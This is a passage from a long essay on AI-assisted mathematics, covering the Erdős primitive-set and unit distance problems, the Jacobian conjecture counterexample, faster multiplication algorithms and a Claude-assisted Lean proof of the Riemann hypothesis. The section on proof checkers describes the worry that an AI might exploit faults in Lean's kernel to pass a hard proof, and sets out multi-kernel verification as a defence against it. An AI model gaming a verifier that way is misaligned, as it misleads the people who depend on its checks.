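The AI may have found the idea partly by luck. Tao noticed that a close variant of the chain, which removes single primes and never prime powers, leads to a much messier pattern of traffic, and he at first called the AI "lucky" to have found the version that worked. Another participant replied that the von Mangoldt chain works for a structural reason, since the traffic n receives depends on its size and not its factors, but he also suspected some luck. Tao also worried about survivor bias. People run these models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes, so a brilliant idea may be one of a great many random attempts. He suggested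 running the model again on the same problem and reporting every result.

Arb Research sent Tao ten new runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model had instructions not to search the internet. From a quick reading, he counted eight that claimed a proof. Those eight took 38 to 67 minutes. Almost all of the runs built a random chain as Lubell did, though none highlighted the von Mangoldt chain. Several reached a slightly sharper result than the original.

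Luck may therefore explain the particular chain in the first proof, but not the approach, because GPT-5.4 Pro regularly starts this problem in a way that specialists had not. This is surprising because a model trained on human text might have picked up the specialists' first step. One explanation is that papers on primitive sets make up a tiny part of its training text, while random chains are a textbook method for families in which no member contains another. Specialists' reading gives more weight to primitive sets than to that method.

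It is much harder to say whether the model also followed an unfamiliar process. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and Tao found that summary chaotic. The model came up with a random chain early, dropped it, looked for a counterexample (a case that would disprove the conjecture), and then returned to the random chain. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary. Someone then questioned the model about its reasoning, but Tao found the answers inconclusive on the two points he cared about most: where the idea came from and why the model hadn't abandoned it like so many other ideas.

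The finished proof gives no reason to think that the process that produced it was alien. A number theorist could have taken every step, and other number theorists did after the proof was rewritten. The model behaved like a "cultural alien" by combining two bodies of human work that nobody had combined for this purpose.

Such successes are still uncommon. *FrontierMath Erdos* was a controlled test of five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. AI systems had already solved some of the more approachable Erdős problems, so the test was harder than the full catalogue had once been. Even so, if most of these problems were open only because specialists had all taken the same wrong first step, systems that don't share their habits should have solved more.

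## The unit distance problem: a false belief held for 80 years

Most people working on the unit distance problem were trying to prove a conjecture that was false. Erdős posed the problem in 1946, and in May 2026 a language model at OpenAI found arrangements of points that refute the answer he had proposed. This differs from the case of primitive sets, where the conjecture was true but specialists took an unhelpful first step towards proving it.

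The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, the mathematician Keith Devlin starts with nine points. Placed one unit apart in a row, they give 8 such pairs, and in a three-by-three grid they give 12. In a large grid, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so the total is about 2n.

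### Why a finer grid does better

If the grid spacing is shrunk to 1/5, points 5 grid spacings apart are one unit apart. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², a point can have 12 neighbors at that distance, four along the grid lines and eight on diagonals. A 16-by-16 grid then has 976 unit-distance pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, compared with 480 at a spacing of 1.

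How many neighbours a distance gives depends on factorisation. Write the point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are the Gaussian integers, and some primes that ordinary whole numbers can't split do split among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The squared distance a² + b² equals (a + bi)(a − bi), so finding the points at a given distance means sharing out factors between a number and its mirror image. Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 adds a choice, and so doubles the number of neighbours:

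| Squared distance, in grid steps | Points at exactly that distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 |

But the grid has to be wider than the distance, which takes roughly as many points as the squared distance. The doublings in the table therefore cost a factor of 13, then 17, then 29, and the price keeps rising. With the best choice of distance, Erdős got about

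n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The double logarithm grows without limit, though very slowly (for n = 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 5.4), so the exponent sinks towards 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He proposed a limit of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The number of pairs would then eventually stay below n^1.01, later below n^1.001, and so on. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved a much weaker limit in 1984, a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since.

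People had reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had beaten the grid in decades of trying. Mathematicians had also shown that a similar conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. And Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved a related conjecture about the minimum number of different distances among n points, which would follow from the unit distance conjecture.

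### From one number system to a sequence of them

OpenAI (2026) announced the counterexample on 20 May. For infinitely many values of n, its model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, where ε is a fixed number greater than zero. OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof and their reflections on it. Their version gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026).

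The new arrangements come from replacing the Gaussian integers with larger systems drawn from number fields. A number field extends the fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations and allowing the usual arithmetic. Adding i gives numbers of the form a + bi, which take two fractions, a and b, to write down. Adding the square root of 5 as well gives numbers that take four. This count is called the degree of the field, and it has no upper limit.

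A prime can split into more factors in a field of higher degree. In the Gaussian integers, 101 has two factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. Adding the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 raises the degree to 64. In that field, 101 splits into 64 factors (in a slightly generalised sense of "factor"), which form 32 mirror-image pairs. Erdős had to use ever larger primes to get more choices. Here the same prime supplies them, so further choices no longer require larger primes.

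The next step turns such a field into points in the plane. The equation x² = 5 has two solutions, so a number built from the square root of 5 has two readings, one using about 2.236 and the other about −2.236. In the proof's fields, which have degree 2f, each number has f readings in the plane, not counting mirror images. Together these readings place the number in a space of 2f dimensions, where the field's whole numbers form a lattice, the higher-dimensional version of a grid. Keeping only the first reading of each lattice point inside a box gives a pattern of points in the plane.

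Dividing a product of factors by its mirror image gives a number that can be used to find pairs of points one unit apart. With Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. In the chosen fields, a number like this has size 1 in every reading. Adding it to a lattice point therefore moves the point just one unit in the plane and in each of the other readings, so a point that isn't too close to the edge stays inside the box.

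Each increase in f then multiplies both the number of points and the number of pairs. Alon and colleagues show that there are constants A and B, with A larger than B, such that

number of points ≤ Bᶠ

number of pairs ≥ ½ Aᶠ

Together these give at least ½ n^(log A / log B) pairs. The exponent is greater than 1 and doesn't decrease as f grows.

The hard part is making A larger than B. Not every combination of factors multiplies out to a number in the field. The combinations fall into classes, and two combinations can yield the kind of number the proof needs only if they belong to the same class. Using a higher power of 101 gives more choices per pair, just as 25 gives more neighbours than 5, and with enough choices some class must contain many combinations. But in most sequences of fields, the number of classes grows and the lattice thins out too fast for this to work. The proof needs an infinite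 sequence of fields in which both effects grow only by a fixed factor per degree and 101 always splits completely. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplied the main tool for building such sequences.

The new construction beats the square grid only for enormous numbers of points. Understanding AI shows a small pattern of the new kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit-distance pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. The gap between the new exponent of 1.014 and the proved upper limit of 4/3 is also still wide. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, mentions a later improvement to about 1.034.

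### Why people missed it

Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, writes in the companion paper that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Far more people therefore missed the answer than for primitive sets.

Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find the disproof. They had to spend serious time on the problem, and to try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős kept saying it was true. They also had to think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's construction to other number fields, and to know enough class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, to recognise that existing theorems could complete the disproof. Many mathematicians met one or two of these conditions, but hardly any met all four.

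The second condition involves an unexamined assumption, and W. T. Gowers, a Fields medallist, admits to having made it. He writes that he had thought about the problem a little, but "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". The success of Guth and Katz had persuaded him that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would follow sooner or later. Gowers imagines guiding an expert to the counterexample with a series of short hints, the first of which is to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof takes one bit of information, but he counts this hint as worth more because experts thought the conjecture was much more likely to be true. Erdős had been more cautious than many of his readers, offering $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

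Dropping the belief would not have been enough, because the obvious way to extend the grid doesn't work. Sawin explains that most people would pick one richer number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. He calculates that this only gives Erdős's old bound again, whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried it would see no gain from a more complicated field, and so no reason to try a sequence of them. The model instead kept the size of the box fixed and increased the degree of the field.

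Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also considered letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. There are many ways to set it up, with different sizes of prime and box, and it is hard to keep any intuition for which will succeed. Like the opening specialists tested by Bilalić and colleagues, he thought of the right plan and gave it up, though in his case this was a sensible decision about how to spend his time.

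Daniel Litt offers two explanations for why a short solution to a famous problem can go undiscovered. People may have anchored on a poor approach or a false belief, or the solution may need ideas from a field that those working on the problem don't know. Both apply here, and he thinks they should make mathematicians uncomfortable, since they suggest that specialisation has caused the profession to miss some good work. The optimistic argument is mostly about anchoring. People could also address gaps in their knowledge without machines, by talking to colleagues in other departments.

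### How alien the proof is

The number theorist Arul Shankar calls the proof extremely ingenious and writes, "I would consider this to be a very 'human' proof." He says that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in parts of number theory, although letting the degree grow is much less common. Mathematicians had also used tools from such towers of fields in coding theory and in packing spheres in high dimensions.

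OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought for this proof, whereas for problem 1196 there was only a summary. The nine mathematicians could follow the chain of thought. One passage raises the possibility that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples. It ends with "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar reports that the model ran through many ideas quickly, then worked towards the proof quite methodically once it reached the crucial one.

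Most of the chain of thought is about building a counterexample, even though the model was trained on a literature that mostly took the conjecture to be true. Shankar suggests this came from some combination of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. If it was largely the predisposition, the model had a different habit from the specialists, one that happened to suit this problem but would have been unproductive if the conjecture had been true.

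The result has been repeated. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's model solves the problem in about half of its runs at the largest computing budget, and that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher in Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to solve it with a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that reached the same central construction over 15 rounds of exploration. Its developers chose the problem after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew it was worth a long attempt. Still, models from two companies found a similar route, which makes it less likely that the proof depended on a peculiarity of one model. Wide reading and a tolerance for long, unpromising calculations would be enough to explain how the models found it.

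Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes people could have found a counterexample themselves. If someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for one, she writes, they would have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

Wood's first claim is hard to test because she made it after reading the answer. In the study by Bilalić and colleagues, chess experts who had seen a short mate badly overestimated how many masters would find it, and Tsimerman warns in the companion paper that a proof always looks obvious once it is finished. His own attempt is some evidence against her claim, though he worked on the problem only briefly, and GPT-5.5's success with a hint is some evidence for it. If she is right, the model's main contribution was to show that the experts should have been looking for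 a counterexample. That would be close to the benefit described in the optimistic argument, and it is much clearer which belief was wrong here than it was with move 37.

Wood also warns against drawing conclusions from this success alone, because it doesn't show how often AI has produced a wrong proof. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. This proof was relatively easy to check. Litt, who knew the number theory, quickly convinced himself. Victor Wang, another of the nine, points out that the digested argument fits into a few pages and suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

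### What people did with it

The experts first simplified the proof. The model had used several primes at once, which required carefully balancing the number of primes against the density of the lattice. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime would do. The model had also built its tower of fields in steps of degree three, apparently to avoid possible "nuisances" with degree two that its chain of thought mentioned. Steps of degree two turned out to be slightly easier to write down.

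Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov had refuted another conjecture associated with Erdős. It concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a set. The numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 different products but 55 sums. The sum-product conjecture holds that no large set can keep both counts low, because at least one must grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets for which both grow more slowly, again from number fields of increasing degree. (For whole numbers the conjecture may still be true.)

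They say that the unit distance counterexample inspired them to revisit the idea, but that the proof, with one small exception, was "almost entirely human-generated". They applied the idea to a different problem, in a new construction that needed much less number theory, which is better evidence of learning than a correct account of the original proof would be. In June, others followed with *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026).

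Bloom is more reserved. He answers "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the counterexample taught people anything about discrete geometry. It shows that number theory is more useful there than people suspected, but it brings no new geometric tools of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin tried to extend the method to the distinct distances problem and to unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both.

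### The Jacobian conjecture: a formula first, reasons later

Two months later, another counterexample appeared with no explanation. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible close up, meaning that two points very near each other never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole.

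On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that Claude Fable had helped to find. It sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that the three images coincide, though the calculation is tedious. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the whole example in the proof checker Isabelle, and others had checked it in Lean by the next day.

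Early reactions were that the example taught people little. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that one could check it but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that it "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people.

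Blumberg's explanation is doubtful, because trying polynomials one after another would be very unlikely to turn up a solution. Terence Tao counted the constraints in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For a map of this degree, a constant determinant requires satisfying about 1,300 equations, while a typical polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

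The same post also contains much of the story that Mathew wanted. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If both factors change slightly, the cubic's three roots barely move, so someone who knows the original factors and sees only the new product can still tell which root came from the linear factor, as long as the original factors had no root in common. The multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes. But given only a cubic, any of its three roots could belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. The remaining step is to show that a suitable collection of such pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao does this by calculation and says that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

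People then built on the explanation. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) starts from a geometric account that David Speyer gave on 23 July and constructs counterexamples in every dimension above two. Arno van den Essen, the author of a 2000 book on the conjecture, wrote *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits a geometric account that Andy Jiang also found using AI and posted in a comment the day after the announcement.

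So the complaint that the formula taught nothing stopped being fair after about two days. It is less clear that the formula exposed a habit. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic is elementary, but no particular false belief stands out as the reason specialists hadn't looked there. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### The belief that multiplication needs n log n steps

Specialists in fast arithmetic did hold a definite false belief. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method taking about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was possible. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, achieved this in 2021, and most experts thought no faster method was possible.

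On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) picks out faster algorithms for multiplication and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Both take fewer than n log n steps, which he says had been a barrier since the 1960s. The new bound for multiplication is n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², so the exponent begins with 54 nines after the decimal point.

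David Harvey, co-author of the 2021 algorithm, called the bound "utterly ridiculous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). He meant that nobody had expected it to be true, whereas most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". He disagrees with the common view that the improvement is tiny. Earlier records had improved on one another by factors smaller than log log n, and any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows those factors.

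Harvey was unusually well placed to learn from the new algorithm because it builds directly on his own. He gave up on reading the paper and questioned Claude about it instead, but after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of it. The experts on the unit distance problem had a simplified proof and a new application in less time, which suggests that a proof's readability matters at least as much as its readers' background.

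For the Fourier transform, OpenAI followed up on 24 November by determining almost exactly the minimum number of steps needed in the standard theoretical model. In this model, each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum is about n√(log n), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. Lean has checked the proof that this many steps are enough and that fewer are not.

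Maier also explains what the old belief rested on. People had proved that n log n steps were necessary, but only under restrictions. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 theorem assumes that no weight in the calculation is larger than 1, and later theorems restrict the calculation's structure or its sensitivity to rounding errors. These restrictions had been published, as had the limits of the Mertens chain for primitive sets. They matter in practice because the new method may need huge or delicate weights. Maier estimates that with a million samples, where log n is roughly 20, even the best conceivable program would run only four or five times faster. Engineers are still right to treat the standard method as the best available.

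Experts have also erred in the other direction. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues saying with extreme confidence that two n-by-n matrices could be multiplied in a number of steps arbitrarily close to n². OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4.

However, these failures are selected examples. As Harvey noted, most of the October results were statements that people already expected to be true, and one of those on Aaronson's list, about whether randomness helps computers with very little memory, had never been in serious doubt. Mathematicians who tried to refute widely believed conjectures would usually fail. This gives each of them a good reason not to try, and helps explain how Erdős's conjecture lasted 80 years.

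## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer and not yet understood

On 20 November 2026, exactly six months after the unit distance proof was released, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July. Mathematicians could read the unit distance proof and soon simplified it, but nobody has read the Riemann proof from start to finish.

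Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, so adding up 1/log t for every whole number t from 2 to x estimates how many primes there are up to x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 here.

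Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number a + bi, and a is called its real part. The sum settles on a value only when a is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line.

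Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the ripple from a zero with real part a grows roughly like xᵃ. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so any zero to the left of it would have a matching zero to the right, whose ripple grows faster. The count of primes therefore stays closest to the estimate if every zero is on the line.

Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Hundreds of papers and books explore its consequences, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Theorems that used to begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer need the condition. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalisation that matters for counting the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

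### Who did what

The announcement was a four-page note, and there was no ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

By his own account, Alpöge set the direction. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he chose to combine two ideas that he had seen work together in a simpler setting. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. But the later stages went beyond what Alpöge knew. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).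 Much of the final argument belongs to a part of number theory that he says he has little command of, so he released a complete proof before he had mastered its mathematics.

Their starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Suppose someone wants to show that an equation has few solutions. They can build a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each of them, in the way that x¹⁰ is at x = 0, the limit drops to ten:

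number of solutions ≤ degree / multiplicity

High multiplicity makes the method powerful, and Stepanov achieved it with derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a function with a great many symmetries, into another with different symmetries. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. The proof has to control a sum over primes and their powers up to some limit X, using the same von Mangoldt function as the proof about primitive sets. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

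*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, explains that the proof uses the lifts, together with other tools, to show that the sum can't rise much above the square root of x anywhere in certain long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would eventually force the sum above that limit, so there are none, and by symmetry there are none to the left either. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit, and the steps after it are fairly standard.

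### What a proof checker establishes

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a guide to such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He recommends asking whether the Lean statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean itself.

A computer can't settle what the statement means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. For some theorems, a person would have to read thousands of lines of definitions to rule out a slip like this.

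The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of it as part of their work on Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share and experts review. The statement takes one line: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, so he and Claude could not have substituted an easier one.

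Someone writing a proof in Lean can also declare any statement to be an axiom, and so could "prove" the hypothesis by assuming it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore lists every axiom the proof depends on. There are three, all standard in Lean. They allow steps that mathematicians take routinely: treating two statements as equal if each implies the other, picking an element from any collection that isn't empty, and treating equivalent objects as a single object.

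That leaves the question of whether Lean itself can be trusted. People write Lean proofs with the help of large, complicated programs, but nobody has to trust those programs, because a small one called the kernel rechecks every step. The kernel is not perfect, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents became good at finding faults in it in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI asked for a hard proof might look for such a fault and exploit it, which would be a very pure form of specification gaming. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to. Still, he built con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

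Checking one proof with several kernels helps because a trick that fools one is unlikely to fool another. Sutherland's results for the Riemann proof were these:

| Checker | What sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's standard checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Separate program, in the language Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Separate program, in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
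| con-leche | Formal proof of its own reliability | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over 3 minutes |

Claude appears on both sides of this, which could be grounds for scepticism. It wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's reliability, under Breitner's close supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude's coding tool. But few theorems have been checked this thoroughly. Both nanoda and lean4lean are older than con-leche, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their full confidence that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

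The checks don't help anyone follow the argument. A kernel checks a routine rearrangement in the same way as the decisive idea, so its result doesn't show which of the million and a half declarations matter. Names don't affect the result either. If a definition deep inside the code had a misleading name, the theorem would still be proved, but a person trying to learn from the code would misunderstand it.

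On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read this one, and they quickly found problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

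### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians had argued about a similar case fifty years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and had a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours and was too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

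In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, meaning go through it in full and see that the conclusion follows. With this proof, people had to accept a crucial step on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as a physicist accepts the result of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon so much that they come to allow "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that people have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians have to trust Simon, but that both groups accept something they can't see for themselves.

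Checking the proof with separate kernels removes much of the worry about reliability, and does so better than any method available in 1976. But the worry that mathematicians can't follow the proof for themselves is greater than it was with Appel and Haken's. Appel and Haken understood their plan, and the computer only worked through the cases. Claude supplied parts of the plan for the Riemann proof, and no one has yet mastered all of it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard told The Register, in a remark McBurnett quotes.

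The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle the mathematician can check it alone. This requires a proof that people can grasp and share. In their account, formal proofs have mainly served to explain why ordinary proofs can be trusted despite gaps and small mistakes, because a good ordinary proof could in principle be made formal. They think mathematicians who now have formal proofs in bulk may need to rethink what they wanted from proofs.

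Their point about depending on someone's word is a good one, but it also applies to a lot of human mathematics. As they acknowledge, mathematicians constantly trust theorems from fields they don't know. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it, which means relying more on machines than on other people's honesty. Checking the proof this way isn't the same as understanding it, but it's much better than taking someone's word for it.

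A mathematician whose theorem depended on the Riemann hypothesis now has an unconditional theorem, usually with a readable argument, and can use the result without understanding Alpöge's proof. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that people wanted more than this. Nearly everyone already believed the hypothesis, so confirming it was only part of what mathematicians hoped to get from a proof, and many cared more about the ideas a proof would require. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the related question of whether mathematicians as a group can be said to know a theorem if not one of them has read its proof.

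### How long the proof really is

The proof is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which also quotes Alpöge as saying of the material, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Alpöge's note had put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated that figure, which made the proof sound more hopeless than it is. Three days after the note, he said the figure was a joke.

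The line count is also misleading. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude translated a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, or about 100,000 lines per page. At that rate, 17 million lines would correspond to a 170-page paper. The comparison is rough, because a paper can cite earlier theorems in a few words, while a Lean author has to prove whatever the library lacks. But a proof that runs to millions of lines can still have an argument that specialists can read.

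Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify the proof enormously. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with the same five theorem statements in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the shorter version the next day, and all six kernels accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). More than 99% of the original code had therefore been unnecessary, but 76,000 lines of Lean are still far from an explanation.

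Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, has also been writing a guide to the proof. Two days after the announcement, his working draft, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language, but doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code guarantees the theorem, so these gaps don't cast doubt on it, but they show how much of the argument still lacks a human-readable account. McBurnett reports that Rubinstein has since produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State has written a 73-page account that identifies the steps it accepts without proof.

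### Tao on digestion

Terence Tao described this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), three months before it arose. He divides digestion, the work that took eight people three weeks for the primitive-set proof, into stages. Someone has to explain the result clearly, and then other mathematicians have to accept it and use it in their own work. In the last and slowest stage, which he calls canonicalization, the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

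Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can take them through these stages. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising. He also warns that polished writing can make the problem worse. A human author usually marks the difficult parts in some way, such as with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. An AI-written text may be equally smooth throughout, which makes it hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

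Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This is milder than De Toffoli and Duede's view, since an incomplete proof can be completed. Alpöge seems to agree with much of what Tao says. He described the release as one step and said he intended to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly.

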